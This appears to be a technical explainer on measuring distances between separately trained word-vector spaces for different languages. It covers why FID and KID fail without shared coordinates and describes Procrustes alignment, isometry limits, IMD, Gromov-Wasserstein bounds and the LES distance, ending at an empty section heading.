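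If the relative orientation of two spaces is random, one can work out what KID measures. Let both clouds be centred on zero with d features. Write m₁ and m₂ for each cloud's average variance over its principal axes, and V₁ and V₂ for how unequal those variances are, measured as their own variance. A₂ is the sum of the squared entries of Σ₁ − Σ₂, divided by d². Expanding the square gives one term for each cloud and a cross term, −2Tr(Σ₁Σ₂). Only the cross term depends on orientation, and over all possible rotations Tr(Σ₁Σ₂) averages d·m₁m₂. The contribution of second moments to KID is then, on average,

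(3/d) × (V₁ + V₂ + (m₁ − m₂)²)

For the cloud and its turned copy, this is (3/2) × (16 + 16 + 0) = 48, which is the average of 96sin²θ over all angles. With hundreds of features, almost every random rotation gives a value close to the average.

V₁ and V₂ are added together, so two languages whose clouds stretch in exactly the same way are not scored as closer for it, and a language with an unusually stretched cloud will be far from every other language. The first term of the Fréchet distance behaves similarly. When the means μ₁ and μ₂ have random relative orientation, the squared distance between them averages |μ₁|² + |μ₂|², which is again a sum of one number for each language. Apart from the comparison of overall size, both quantities contain very little information about how two particular languages relate.

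### Why ordinary image evaluation avoids the problem

This problem does not affect the standard use of FID and KID, in which one frozen network processes both sets of images, so a rotated cloud reflects a real difference between them. Suppose the horizontal coordinate in the example tracked brightness and the vertical one the amount of greenery. The original cloud would represent photographs that vary greatly in brightness and little in greenery, and its rotated copy would represent the reverse. A Fréchet distance of 8 would correctly penalize a generator that made this mistake.

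The same holds for text if a single network encodes both collections. *Training language GANs from Scratch*, a 2019 paper on text generators, computes a Fréchet distance between generated and real sentences using one fixed sentence encoder for both. The embeddings therefore share a coordinate system, although the score has other weaknesses, such as sensitivity to sentence length.

The same problem arises when the two sets of vectors come from different networks, as with the internal features of two models or one model's vectors from before and after retraining. To use FID or KID there, researchers must first put both sets in common coordinates, either by rotating one space onto the other or by re-encoding all the original data with one network.

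### Rotating one space onto the other

The standard method of rotation is orthogonal Procrustes, named after the bandit of Greek myth who made travellers fit his bed. It needs a list of items that appear in both spaces, such as a bilingual dictionary, and the same number of features in each. Maystre and colleagues set out the steps:

1. Put the vectors of the listed items from the first space into the columns of a matrix X, and those of their partners from the second space into the same columns of Y.
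2. Compute the matrix YXᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns.
3. Factor it by singular value decomposition into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal, meaning that they only rotate or reflect, and Σ is diagonal.
4. Multiply U by Vᵀ to get Q, and apply Q to every vector in the first space.

Q is the rotation or reflection that brings the paired vectors closest together on average. Because it preserves distances, it doesn't change the shape of the first cloud. In the two-dimensional example, given a list pairing each point with its rotated copy, Procrustes would undo the rotation and both scores would fall to zero. The four clumps would still score zero against the original cloud, because alignment doesn't add the higher moments that the scores leave out.

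Procrustes alignment assumes that the two spaces are nearly isometric. Maystre and colleagues bound the alignment error when they are not. If the dot products between items have a root-mean-square difference of δ between the two spaces, the mean squared distance between paired items after alignment is at most √(2D) × δ, where D is the number of features. For vectors of length 1 with 300 features, the bound is about 0.24 when δ is 0.01. This is a useful guarantee, because two unrelated vectors of length 1 typically have a squared distance of 2. When δ is 0.08, the bound is also about 2, so it guarantees almost nothing.

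Some methods need no dictionary. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) adapts the two-player training of GANs. One network is trained to distinguish rotated vectors of the first language from vectors of the second, while the rotation is adjusted to make them harder to tell apart. Frequent words that end up as each other's nearest neighbours then form a provisional dictionary, from which Procrustes computes a better rotation. For English to Italian, the method found the right translation 66.2% of the time, against 63.7% for the best method that used a real dictionary. *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes* (2018) describes a method that searches for the rotation and the word matching together, and reports significantly better results than adversarial training.

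Without a dictionary, these methods can align the clouds only by their shapes, so they depend even more heavily on isometry. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, ran the method of Conneau and colleagues on more languages. It scored 81.89% from English to Spanish, but 0.09% to Finnish, 0.07% to Greek and zero to Estonian. A crude dictionary of words spelled identically in both languages raised those last three scores to between 28% and 43%. Part of the failure was instability, since in roughly one run in ten the method did about as well on these languages as on Turkish, where it scored 32.71%.

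### How far word-vector spaces are from isometric

Søgaard and colleagues also tested the assumption directly. They linked each word to its nearest neighbours and checked whether the resulting networks had the same structure in two languages. The networks differed for the ten most frequent English nouns and their German translations. They matched for only one of ten random samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations. The test is strict, since a single changed neighbour is enough to fail it, and the English–Spanish rotation worked well even though most samples failed.

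In *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019) used a graded measure, the Gromov-Hausdorff distance. It is the largest gap between a point in one cloud and its nearest neighbour in the other after the best possible isometry. Calculating it exactly is infeasible, so they estimated a lower bound from the 5,000 most frequent words in each language. They then compared this estimate with the translation accuracy of a method that uses a dictionary and one that does not.

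| Language pair | Estimated Gromov-Hausdorff distance | Accuracy without a dictionary (%) | Accuracy with a dictionary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | 0.17 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| English–Spanish | 0.20 | 81.7 | 84.1 |
| English–Ukrainian | 0.34 | 29.1 | 38.3 |
| English–Russian | 0.44 | 44.0 | 57.9 |
| English–Hindi | 0.50 | 34.6 | 37.3 |
| English–Korean | 0.92 | 5.1 | 37.5 |

The correlation between distance and accuracy without a dictionary had a magnitude of 0.87 across the language pairs tested. Ukrainian is an exception because it is closer to English than Russian is but harder to translate. The dictionary made little difference for French but a large difference for Korean. *IsoVec* (2022) concludes that the isometry assumption fails for distant languages and subject areas, where methods without a dictionary would be most useful.

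These departures might reflect the languages themselves or only the quality of the vectors, and the difference matters for any attempt to measure relations between languages. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard, who had documented the failures, argued mostly for vector quality in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (2020). They aligned English with English, training the vectors on one side with less text or for less time. Every frequent word matched itself only when the smaller side had at least a million sentences, and rarer words needed five million. Most small languages have less text than that on Wikipedia. When the researchers cut the Spanish text to the size of the Quechua Wikipedia, Spanish became as hard to align with English as Quechua was.

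They also compared Spanish with Basque, scoring each language's alignment with English from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.291 with all the available text, and it shrank to 0.129 after they matched the amount of text and the topics and removed inflections. It narrowed because Spanish fell further, from 0.757 to 0.533, while Basque fell from 0.466 to 0.404. The experiment shows that poor training can produce a large gap, but the gap that remains may be linguistic. The amount of text doesn't explain every failure either. In the 2018 paper, the method without a dictionary scored zero on Finnish even with a corpus of 1.7 billion words.

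Draganov and Skiena (2024), in *The Shape of Word Embeddings*, present evidence that the residue contains information about the languages. They took vectors for 81 Indo-European languages, discarded the words, and compared the clouds only by features of their shape, such as connected pieces and holes. They built family trees from the distances and compared them with a reference tree. The trees were significantly closer to the reference than chance would explain, at the 5% level, in 484 of 864 combinations of settings. Chance alone would produce about 43, although the combinations are not independent. The trees were imprecise, and the researchers concede that more careful training might remove the differences. They argue that the flaws in training would then correlate with language history, since the trees could not otherwise resemble the reference.

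Departures from isometry limit how well any rotation can align two languages, but a distance based on shape depends on them. If the clouds of all languages were exact rotations of one another, every such distance would be zero and could not reveal language families.

Modern text encoders have a similar problem even within one language. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, encoded the same texts with two separately trained encoders and compared the distances between pairs of texts. The distances in the two spaces had a correlation above 0.8 among close pairs and about zero among distant pairs. Low values are more likely because each correlation covers only pairs within one band of distance, but the drop is still steep. The drop matters for the Fréchet distance because a cloud's total variance is half the average squared distance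 over all pairs of points, most of which are far apart. Maystre and colleagues found that rotation made search across two different text encoders much better, but search depends mainly on neighbours, and a rotation good enough for finding neighbours could still leave the covariances poorly matched.

### One encoder for every language

A multilingual encoder is a single network trained on text in many languages. Passing every collection through it gives vectors with the same features and length, so FID-style and KID-style scores are at least well defined without a dictionary.

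In a shared coordinate system, related languages can lie closer together. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) compares 58 languages in mBERT, an early multilingual encoder, and finds that similarity between their vectors reflects language families. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) finds that sentences with the same content in Spanish, Portuguese and French form three clusters, with the Spanish and Portuguese clusters much closer to each other than to the French one. The analysis uses the average vector of each language, and the first term of the Fréchet distance is the squared distance between two such averages. Even that crude score could probably detect some kinship between languages if they share an encoder.

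The same result shows a weakness of the method, which relies on a sentence and its translation getting nearly the same vector. Often they do not. *Do Multilingual Encoders Produce Language-Consistent Semantic IDs?* (2026) tests 20,000 product listings in E5-large, a widely used encoder. On a scale where identical directions have distance 0, a light English paraphrase was 0.011 from the original, a Spanish translation 0.081 and a Japanese one 0.113. Vectors from a second encoder, LaBSE, revealed the language somewhat less, but a classifier could still identify it 84.6% of the time. The Fréchet distance between an English collection and its perfect translation would therefore be above zero, and the score alone would not separate the effect of language from a difference in content.

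The effect is large enough to disrupt ordinary search. In *LANGSAE EDITING*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) pooled passages in ten languages and searched them with Chinese questions, using the same family of encoder. After they removed the correct answers from the top twenty results, an average of 16.96 Chinese passages remained, against 0.39 in the other nine languages combined. They then trained a second network to find and suppress the parts of each vector that marked its language, which cut the average number of Chinese passages to 5.32 and improved the search results. The same editing might remove the signal that someone studying language families wants to measure.

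The choice of encoder also affects the measured distances. *QuanLing* (2026) ranks the six pairs among four Romance languages by distance, once with mBERT and once with LaBSE. The rankings agree in four of six positions, including the closest and most distant pairs. Such distances partly depend on how the encoder was trained. Kim and colleagues suggest that features active across several languages may come from shared scripts, how the encoder splits words into pieces, or quirks of the training text.

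A multilingual encoder also needs the original text, so it cannot convert word vectors that already exist in separate spaces, such as those Tsitsulin and colleagues trained on the Wikipedias of sixteen languages.

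## The test on word vectors from sixteen languages

Tsitsulin and colleagues measured the distances among their sixteen sets of word vectors in three ways and looked for language families in the results.

### The experiment

The test used sixteen editions of Wikipedia: Polish, Russian, Greek, Hungarian, Turkish, Arabic, Hebrew, English, Simple English, Swedish, German, Spanish, Dutch, Portuguese, Vietnamese and Waray-Waray, a language of the Philippines. Simple English is a simplified form of English, so the editions cover fifteen languages. The researchers trained word2vec vectors on the latest snapshot of each edition, which gave sixteen clouds of points, with one point per word.

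The researchers computed FID, KID and IMD for each of the 120 pairs of languages. Because the data contained no images, they didn't use an Inception network. FID here is the Fréchet distance between two languages' sets of word vectors, and KID applies its usual kernel to the same vectors. IMD, the Intrinsic Multi-scale Distance, links each word to its nearest neighbours in the same language and compares the resulting networks, so it never compares coordinates across languages.

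They averaged the scores over 100 runs but do not state what changed between runs. In the paper's image experiments, each run drew a new random sample, so here each run probably drew a new sample of words. Averaging over new samples reduces sampling noise, but it cannot remove random effects of training if each language has only one set of vectors.

The researchers plotted each score as a heatmap, with a row and a column for every language and colours showing the distances between them. They report that IMD identified similar languages, and they name the Slavic, Semitic and Romance groups. The Fréchet and KID heatmaps, with the languages in the same order, showed no meaningful structure, which the researchers attribute to both scores being extrinsic.

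Random orientations would produce this failure. Much of a Fréchet grid would then consist of sums a + b, where a and b each depend on only one language, so the grid would show stripes instead of language families. The experiment is good evidence that the raw scores are useless on separately trained vectors, but weaker evidence that IMD finds language families.

### How much the IMD grid can show

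Excluding Simple English, the test has 105 pairs of languages, and only nine of them fall within one branch of a family. Six are pairs of Germanic languages (English, Swedish, German and Dutch). The other three are Polish and Russian, Spanish and Portuguese, and Arabic and Hebrew. The three groups the researchers name, Slavic, Romance and Semitic, therefore each contain only one distance.

The researchers judged the grouping by eye and reported no score for its agreement with a language tree. Blocks in a heatmap also depend on the order of its rows. The order here mostly follows language families, but Dutch sits between Spanish and Portuguese, and the paper does not explain how the researchers chose the order. An order that suited IMD better than the other two scores could have made IMD's groups easier to see.

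A second plot shows distances from one reference language. The caption gives Simple English as the reference, but the axis includes Simple English and omits English, so the reference was probably English. The axis starts with Swedish, Simple English, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Dutch, and ends with Waray-Waray, Arabic, Hebrew and Vietnamese. If the languages are in order of IMD, as seems likely, Spanish and Portuguese are closer to English by this measure than German and Dutch are, although English is a Germanic language. The broad pattern is still sensible, because most of the languages distant from English are at the far end.

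An earlier test with another intrinsic distance placed English differently. In *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared the 2,000 most frequent words of several languages using the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which matches relations within each set instead of positions. The Romance languages were close together and Chinese was far from everything. English was remarkably isolated, and about as far from German as from French. Russian was unexpectedly close to the Romance languages, which they tentatively attributed to its rich system of word endings. They too judged the pattern by eye, and they warned that corpus size might explain some of it.

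The same warning applies to the sixteen Wikipedias, which differ greatly in size and quality. Vulić and colleagues note that a bot wrote most of the Swedish and Waray-Waray articles. They also found a correlation of 0.72 between the size of a language's Wikipedia and how well its vectors could be aligned with English ones. IMD probably responds to the amount of text as well, because it uses the same kind of information as one of their measures of isometry, which compares eigenvalues from networks of nearest neighbours.

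Two details suggest that differences in the text do not fully explain the distances. The Simple English edition is far smaller than the English one, yet it is close to English on the axis. Swedish and Waray-Waray are at opposite ends, even though the same bot wrote many of the articles in both editions. IMD obeys the triangle inequality, so two languages at very different distances from English cannot be close to each other.

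IMD also depends strongly on training settings. In a separate test on English alone, Tsitsulin and colleagues trained vectors of different lengths, from 4 numbers per word to 512, and measured IMD between them. The colour scale for that test runs to about 250, against about 150 for the grid of languages. The English lengths were extreme, and the sixteen languages must have shared one length, or the Fréchet distance would be undefined. Even so, two sets of vectors from the same language and text can be very far apart in IMD.

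### Controls for the grouping

A permutation test would replace judgement by eye. It would measure the difference between the mean IMD of the nine related pairs and that of the other 96, then shuffle the language names many thousands of times and count how often a random assignment gives a difference at least as large. The same test would work for the Fréchet distance and KID, and it would not depend on the order of the rows.

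Training word vectors for each language several times, on different random halves of its text, would show how far apart two sets of vectors can be when the language is the same. If two English sets were as far apart as the Polish and Russian sets, the closeness of Polish and Russian would be weak evidence that the two languages are similar.

The amount and subject of the text should also be equal across languages. Vulić and colleagues cut the Spanish Wikipedia to sizes from 50,000 sentences, comparable to the Amharic edition, to 10 million, comparable to the Ukrainian one. Fitz (2022), in *The Shape of Words*, controlled for both amount and subject by collecting 200,000 sentences in each of six languages from news articles on the same topics and from the same period. Fitz studied which words occur near one another in the raw text, without training vectors, and counted holes in the resulting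 structure. The languages still differed. French had more one-dimensional holes than English but fewer two-dimensional ones, and only Japanese had clear structure in three dimensions.

News corpora of that size would be too small for word vectors, since even aligning English with English required about a million sentences. A better test would need at least that many sentences on matched subjects in each language, which may be impossible for Waray-Waray.

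### Rotating first

The experiment does not show why FID and KID failed. Unlike them, IMD ignores orientation and uses more than the first two or three moments, and either difference could explain the result. Tsitsulin and colleagues did not try aligning the clouds by rotation before computing the Fréchet distance, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

For the Fréchet distance, this control needs no dictionary. Suppose that we centre both clouds on zero and then rotate one of them to make the distance as small as possible. The best rotation matches the longest axis of one cloud with the longest axis of the other, then the next longest with the next longest, and so on. The remaining distance is

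(√λ₁ − √λ′₁)² + (√λ₂ − √λ′₂)² + …

where λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the first cloud along its principal axes, from largest to smallest, and λ′₁, λ′₂, … are those of the second. For the cloud with variances 9 and 1 and its quarter turn, this gives (3 − 3)² + (1 − 1)² = 0, instead of the 8 that the raw coordinates give. The formula uses only second moments, but it is intrinsic.

The clouds should also have the same overall size. Doubling every vector in both clouds quadruples the Fréchet distance but leaves each word's nearest neighbours, and therefore IMD, unchanged. The paper describes no rescaling, so part of the Fréchet grid may reflect which languages had longer vectors. KID's third moments have no equally simple formula, so testing KID would require rotating the vectors, for example by Procrustes with a dictionary.

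Some evidence suggests that the rotated score would pick up some differences between languages. *The Secret is in the Spectra* (2020) compares thousands of language pairs using statistics of each space's spectrum, which describes how far the word vectors spread along each principal axis. These measures correlated strongly with performance on four cross-lingual tasks, including word translation and machine translation, and did so better than earlier measures of isometry. They also captured information that conventional measures of language distance miss, and combining the two improved the predictions further. Second moments therefore seem to contain information about a pair of languages even when orientation is ignored, though not necessarily about their kinship.

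A simpler check would use the existing grid of Fréchet distances. Neighbour joining, a standard method for building family trees from distances, corrects each distance for how far the two languages are from all the others. If every distance is the sum of a fixed term for each language and a term specific to the pair, this correction removes the two fixed terms exactly. Any kinship hidden by the stripes could then appear in the tree.

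### Language trees from pieces and holes

Draganov and Skiena supplied the kind of score that the sixteen-language test lacked, but for other languages and with another intrinsic distance. Their distance comes from persistent homology, which places a ball around every point and grows all the balls at the same rate. As the balls grow, separate pieces merge, and holes open and then fill in. The method records the ball size at which each piece or hole appears and disappears.

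In the drawing of an oval ring around a clump of dots, the balls on the ring soon join and enclose a hole, which lasts until the balls fill the empty band. Long-lived features like this are part of the drawing's overall shape.

The procedure for languages has six steps:

1. Take the 10,000 most frequent words in each language, with 300-number vectors trained separately on web text and Wikipedia.
2. Compute the distance between every two words of the same language, either in a straight line or by the angle between their vectors.
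3. Record when features appear and disappear. The features are separate pieces, loops or enclosed hollows.
4. Compare the records of two languages, by one of four methods, to get a single distance between them.
5. Build a family tree from the distances, either by neighbour joining or by repeatedly merging the two groups with the smallest average distance.
6. Measure how far the tree is from the one in Ethnologue, a widely used catalogue of languages, and compare the result with 100,000 copies of the tree whose language names are shuffled.

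With three sets of languages and six measures of distance between trees, these choices make 864 combinations. Of the 484 combinations below the 5% level, 177 had a tree that beat at least 99.5% of its shuffled copies. Chance alone would produce about four such results among the 864. One tree beat all 100,000 of its shuffled copies. The probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 100,000 for a single combination, and it is still below 1% after multiplying by 864 to allow for the number of attempts. Draganov and Skiena give a much smaller figure, about 3 in a billion, but it assumes that the scores of the shuffled trees follow a bell curve.

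On average, the trees were about two standard deviations closer to the reference than their shuffled copies, which is a real but modest signal. Draganov and Skiena stress that they did not set out to improve on existing language trees, and they expect methods based on related words to do far better.

Merging by average distance gave 114 of the 177 strongest results, and neighbour joining gave the other 63. Among the ways of comparing records, the bottleneck distance, which depends only on the worst mismatch, had the lowest average score. Earlier researchers used Gromov-Hausdorff estimates based on this distance for word vectors. Its low score is probably due to outliers, such as the stray token "U-", which distorted one of the English records.

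Draganov and Skiena did not rescale the clouds, so the straight-line distances also depend on the clouds' overall size. Size does not seem to explain the result, because angles between vectors do not depend on it and gave trees of about the same quality. With loops as the feature, the trees were on average 2.52 standard deviations better than chance using angles and 2.43 using straight-line distances.

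They checked the effect of small corpora by repeating the analysis on the 30 and 50 languages whose Wikipedias have the most articles. The tree was at least two standard deviations better than chance in 155 of 288 combinations with 30 languages, 162 with 50 and 134 with all 81. Poorly trained vectors from small languages are therefore not the source of the signal. But the number of articles is an imperfect guide to the quality of the text, as the Swedish bot shows, and related languages may have similar amounts of text. A tree built from corpus sizes alone would show how much this similarity matters.

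The study did not compute FID or KID, so it does not settle the comparison with them. Because all its languages are Indo-European, it also cannot show whether shape separates languages outside that family, such as Turkish and Hungarian.

### Family, geography and the choice of score

Contact between neighbours, as well as shared ancestry, may explain why some languages group together. Polish and Russian, Spanish and Portuguese, and Arabic and Hebrew are related pairs that also have a history of such contact. *Neighbors and relatives* (2025) measures distances between languages in a shared space of speech recordings and finds effects of both ancestry and contact. Most languages lie close to their relatives, but Moksha and Mari, Uralic languages of Russia, are closer to the East Slavic languages than to other Uralic ones.

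*Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026) separates the influences of language family and geography for 81 languages. It compares the relations among concepts within each language, a largely intrinsic approach, and models the differences between languages using family distance and geographical distance together. Languages more distant in family differed more in every domain of meaning. Languages farther apart geographically clearly differed more on social and cultural concepts, but in one of the two encoders they differed less on concepts of nature and motion. The vectors come from multilingual encoders, so the study does not test unaligned data, but the same model would work on a grid of IMD values.

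An overall score for the agreement depends heavily on which language pairs it includes. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, compared the distances between languages inside a translation model with how differently those languages pronounce basic words. The correlation over all 88 languages was only 0.13, or 0.24 when the model saw each word without a surrounding sentence. Within subfamilies it was 0.65. About 82% of the pairs were from different families, where pronunciations differ almost uniformly, leaving little variation to correlate. Mathewson tested the result within subfamilies by shuffling only inside each one, so that the broad division into families could not produce it.

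Agreement with a reference tree can also overstate how good a tree is. *Self-Supervised Lexical Representation Learning for Fast, Large-Scale Phylogenetic Inference* (2026) builds a tree from the sounds of words and checks it four languages at a time against Glottolog, another catalogue of languages. The tree matches Glottolog on 96.5% of the groups of four that Glottolog resolves. The researchers note that the overwhelming majority of these groups contain languages from at least two families, which are easier to tell apart than close relatives. *Neural Recovery of Historical Lexical Structure in Bantu Languages from Modern Data* (2026) takes on a harder problem because it stays within one branch. Its tree of fourteen Bantu languages, built from embeddings, groups Kikuyu, Kamba and Meru together, as Glottolog does.

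The sixteen Wikipedias provide little data for such a test. Of the 105 pairs of languages, 68 are between languages from different families, and Germanic is the only branch with more than two members. A test that shuffled names within branches would therefore depend on the six distances among English, Swedish, German and Dutch.

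## Distances that compare shape without shared coordinates

IMD, which grouped related languages in the test on sixteen Wikipedias, takes little compute and is a lower bound on a version of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already applied the Gromov-Wasserstein distance to word vectors.

### Matching relations instead of positions

The Fréchet distance comes from the cheapest pairing of two clouds, where the cost of a pair is the gap between the two positions. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance also searches for the cheapest pairing, but it changes the cost. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes it as a comparison of spaces through their internal distances. If a matching sends x to y and x′ to y′, the distance between x and x′ should be close to the distance between y and y′. In the form that Xu and Wu (2026), in *Distance-Matrix Wasserstein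 Statistics for Scalable Gromov-Wasserstein Learning*, use, the distance GW satisfies

GW^p = min over π of Σ |d(x, x′) − d(y, y′)|^p × π(x, y) × π(x′, y′)

Here d is the distance between two points in the same dataset, and π(x, y) is the share of the total weight that the matching moves from x to y. The sum runs over every pair of points in one dataset combined with every pair in the other. A larger p penalises big mismatches more heavily.

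For example, take three points at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and three points in a row, spaced 1 apart. The distances are 1, 1, 1 in the triangle and 1, 1, 2 in the row. Every one-to-one matching pairs two of the row's distances with equal distances in the triangle, and the distance of 2 with a distance of 1. There are nine ordered pairs of points, counting each point with itself, and the mismatched pair accounts for two of them. With p = 1 the cost is 2/9, or about 0.22.

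The Gromov-Wasserstein distance is zero exactly when one dataset is an isometric copy of the other, with the same weights. It is therefore 0 between the stretched Gaussian cloud and its copy rotated by 90 degrees, which had a Fréchet distance of 8 and a KID of 96. It is above zero between the original cloud and the four isolated clumps, which neither of those scores distinguishes from the cloud.

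The best matching is hard to find. Unlike in ordinary optimal transport, the penalty for sending x to y depends on where all the other points go, because each term multiplies two entries of the matching. Two datasets of 10,000 points each give a matching with 100 million entries, and evaluating the sum directly for one matching involves 10¹⁶ terms. The problem is also nonconvex, so a search that improves the matching step by step can stop at one that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Xu and Wu ran an exact solver only on graphs of up to 120 nodes, and left out a faster approximate solver at 1,000 nodes.

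Gromov-Wasserstein distance is also hard to estimate from samples. *Convergence of empirical Gromov-Wasserstein distance* (2025) shows that the worst-case error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/d) above four dimensions, where n is the number of samples and d is the smaller of the two datasets' dimensions. No other estimator can do much better. Halving the error takes about 32 times as many samples in 10 dimensions and about 1,000 times as many in 20.

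### Lower bounds

A practical alternative is to compute a lower bound on the true distance, which is much easier than computing the distance itself. If the lower bound is large, the datasets must differ, but if it is small, they may still differ.

Facundo Mémoli, who introduced the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, also gave three lower bounds for it. *A Novel Sliced Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (2025) describes them. One compares how far each point lies from the rest on average. Another compares the lists of all distances within each dataset. The most detailed compares points by their lists of distances to the other points in their own dataset.

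The nine ordered pairs in the triangle have distances 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the nine in the row have 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2. Matching these sorted lists leaves an average gap of 2/9. The one-to-one matchings above give the same value, so no matching with split weights can give a lower one.

The lower bound can be zero even when the shapes are different. Xu and Wu give two four-point examples with the same list of pairwise distances. In a square ring, where each point is linked to the next, four pairs of points are one step apart and two pairs are two steps apart. A triangle with a fourth point attached to one corner has the same counts.

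### How IMD works

Tsitsulin and colleagues start from a version of the distance that Mémoli published in 2011. It replaces the distance between two points with the amount of heat that flows from one to the other in time t. The calculation has five steps.

1. Find the five nearest neighbours of every point in a dataset, and link two points if either is among the other's five.
2. Build the normalised Laplacian of this graph, a matrix with 1 on the diagonal, −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) for each pair of linked points i and j, and 0 elsewhere. Here dᵢ is the number of links that point i has.
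3. Find its eigenvalues λ, which lie between 0 and 2.
4. Add up exp(−λt) over all the eigenvalues. This is the heat trace at time t.
5. Do the same for the second dataset. IMD is the largest value, over t from 0.1 to 10, of exp(−2(t + 1/t)) times the gap between the two heat traces.

The heat trace can be described with a random walk. A walker starts at a point and, on average once per unit of time, jumps to a randomly chosen linked neighbour. Each diagonal entry of the heat matrix is the probability that the walker is at its starting point at time t, and the heat trace is the sum of these probabilities over all points. It equals the number of points at t = 0 and approaches the number of separate pieces in the graph as t grows, because a walker can never leave its own piece. The heat trace therefore reflects the links close to each point at short times and the overall layout at long times.

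The heat trace gives a lower bound because it does not depend on any matching. Consider the table of heat flows between all pairs of points at time t. The sum of the squares of its entries equals the heat trace at time 2t, and reordering the points does not change it. If the two sums differ, no matching can make the two tables agree, and the difference sets a minimum for the mismatch. The bound that Tsitsulin and colleagues take from Mémoli's work uses the gap between the traces themselves:

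spectral Gromov-Wasserstein distance ≥ max over t of exp(−2(t + 1/t)) × |difference in heat traces|

The weight exp(−2(t + 1/t)) peaks at about 0.018 at t = 1. It falls to about 7% of that at t = 3 and t = 1/3, and at t = 10 it is about ten million times smaller than the peak. Tsitsulin and colleagues describe this as favouring medium-scale differences. The score is fairly local, since a walker makes only about one jump by t = 1. An extra cluster moves only a few of the thousands of eigenvalues, so it barely changes the trace at t = 1. It would stand out at long times, but the weight there is close to zero. IMD probably responds mostly to differences in linking that affect many points at once.

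### A worked example on three points

A triangle and a path are both graphs on three points. Every point in the triangle is linked to the other two, but only the middle point of the path is. The eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian are 0, 1.5, 1.5 for the triangle and 0, 1, 2 for the path.

At t = 1, the heat traces are

- triangle: 1 + e^(−1.5) + e^(−1.5) = 1.446
- path: 1 + e^(−1) + e^(−2) = 1.503

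The gap is 0.057. Multiplying it by the weight, e^(−4) = 0.0183, gives about 0.0010. Repeating this for other times gives a maximum of about 0.0011 near t = 1.1, and this maximum is the IMD between the two graphs.

The full spectral distance is also easy to find here, because all one-to-one matchings with the triangle are equivalent and splitting the weights does not lower the distance. It is about 0.0047, and IMD is less than a quarter of that. The heat trace uses only the return probabilities, while the full distance also compares the heat flow between different points. The largest mismatch comes from the two ends of the path, which exchange much less heat than any two corners of the triangle.

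Implementations scale IMD differently. The copy of the program that NVIDIA (2021) distributes divides each trace by the number of points and multiplies by a million, which would turn 0.0011 into about 357. IMD values from different programs are therefore comparable only if the programs use the same scaling.

### Estimating the trace

Finding every eigenvalue of a graph with tens of thousands of points is too slow, so Tsitsulin and colleagues estimate the sum directly. The first part of their method uses random vectors v whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of v·Mv over many such vectors approaches the trace of the matrix M, because each diagonal entry of M is multiplied by a square, which averages to 1, and each off-diagonal entry is multiplied by a product of two independent numbers, which averages to 0.

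The second part, the Lanczos algorithm, avoids building the heat matrix. It repeatedly multiplies the random vector by the Laplacian and condenses the result into a small matrix, here 10 by 10. The eigenvalues of that small matrix and their weights give a close approximation of v·Mv. The same ten eigenvalues work for every t, and each multiplication uses only the links in the graph.

The default settings are 10 Lanczos steps and 100 random vectors. In theory, even 10,000 vectors guarantee only that the error is on the order of 1%, but in practice the researchers measured an error of about 0.1% with 100 vectors. They also reduce the random error by calculating part of the trace exactly, which is possible because the eigenvalues of a normalised Laplacian always add up to the number of points.

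With a fast approximate search for neighbours, the running time grows almost in proportion to the number of points. A program can also store and reuse each dataset's heat trace, so comparing all 120 pairs of sixteen languages requires only sixteen traces for a given set of samples. The exact Gromov-Wasserstein distance would require a separate search for each pair.

### Comparing eigenvalues one by one

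Shnitzer and colleagues argued that IMD loses information by adding the eigenvalues together before comparing them. Their log-Euclidean signature distance (LES) starts from similarities between all pairs of points, instead of a short list of neighbours:

1. Give each pair of points the similarity exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ² is twice the median squared distance in the dataset.
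2. Rescale the similarities to reduce the effect of uneven sampling, then again so that those from each point add up to 1. The result describes one step of a random walk that favours nearby points.
3. Estimate the largest eigenvalues of this matrix, 200 or 500 of them in the paper, and sort them from largest to smallest.
4. Add a small constant γ to each eigenvalue and take its logarithm.
5. Square the difference between the two datasets' logarithms at each position in the list, and add up the squares to get the squared LES distance.

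LES is also a lower bound, but on the log-Euclidean distance, which compares the logarithms of the two datasets' whole matrices entry by entry and so requires knowing which point corresponds to which. LES compares only the sorted eigenvalues, and the result cannot exceed the log-Euclidean distance under any correspondence. Shnitzer and colleagues note that LES also works on covariance matrices, where it would compare the spread along the same principal axes as the rotated Fréchet distance, but on a logarithmic scale.

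The three-point graphs show why comparing eigenvalues position by position matters. With the heat eigenvalues at t = 1 in place of the similarity matrix, the triangle has 1, e^(−1.5), e^(−1.5) and the path has 1, e^(−1), e^(−2). The path is higher by 0.145 at the second position and lower by 0.088 at the third. These differences partly cancel in the heat trace, leaving 0.057. LES compares the logarithms, which are 0, −1.5, −1.5 for the triangle and 0, −1, −2 for the path. It squares the differences before adding them, so they don't cancel, and the squared distance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

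Logarithms also give weight to small eigenvalues. The values e^(−10) and e^(−20) are both almost zero, so the difference between them would barely affect IMD, while their logarithms differ by 10. Small eigenvalues are often mostly noise, however, and the constant γ limits their influence. The difference between the logarithms falls from 10 to 8.2 with γ = 10⁻⁸ and to 1.7 with γ = 10⁻⁵, so the user's choice of γ can affect the result considerably. Shnitzer and colleagues used values between these two, chosen according to the size of the smallest eigenvalues and the expected noise.

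### Tests of LES against IMD

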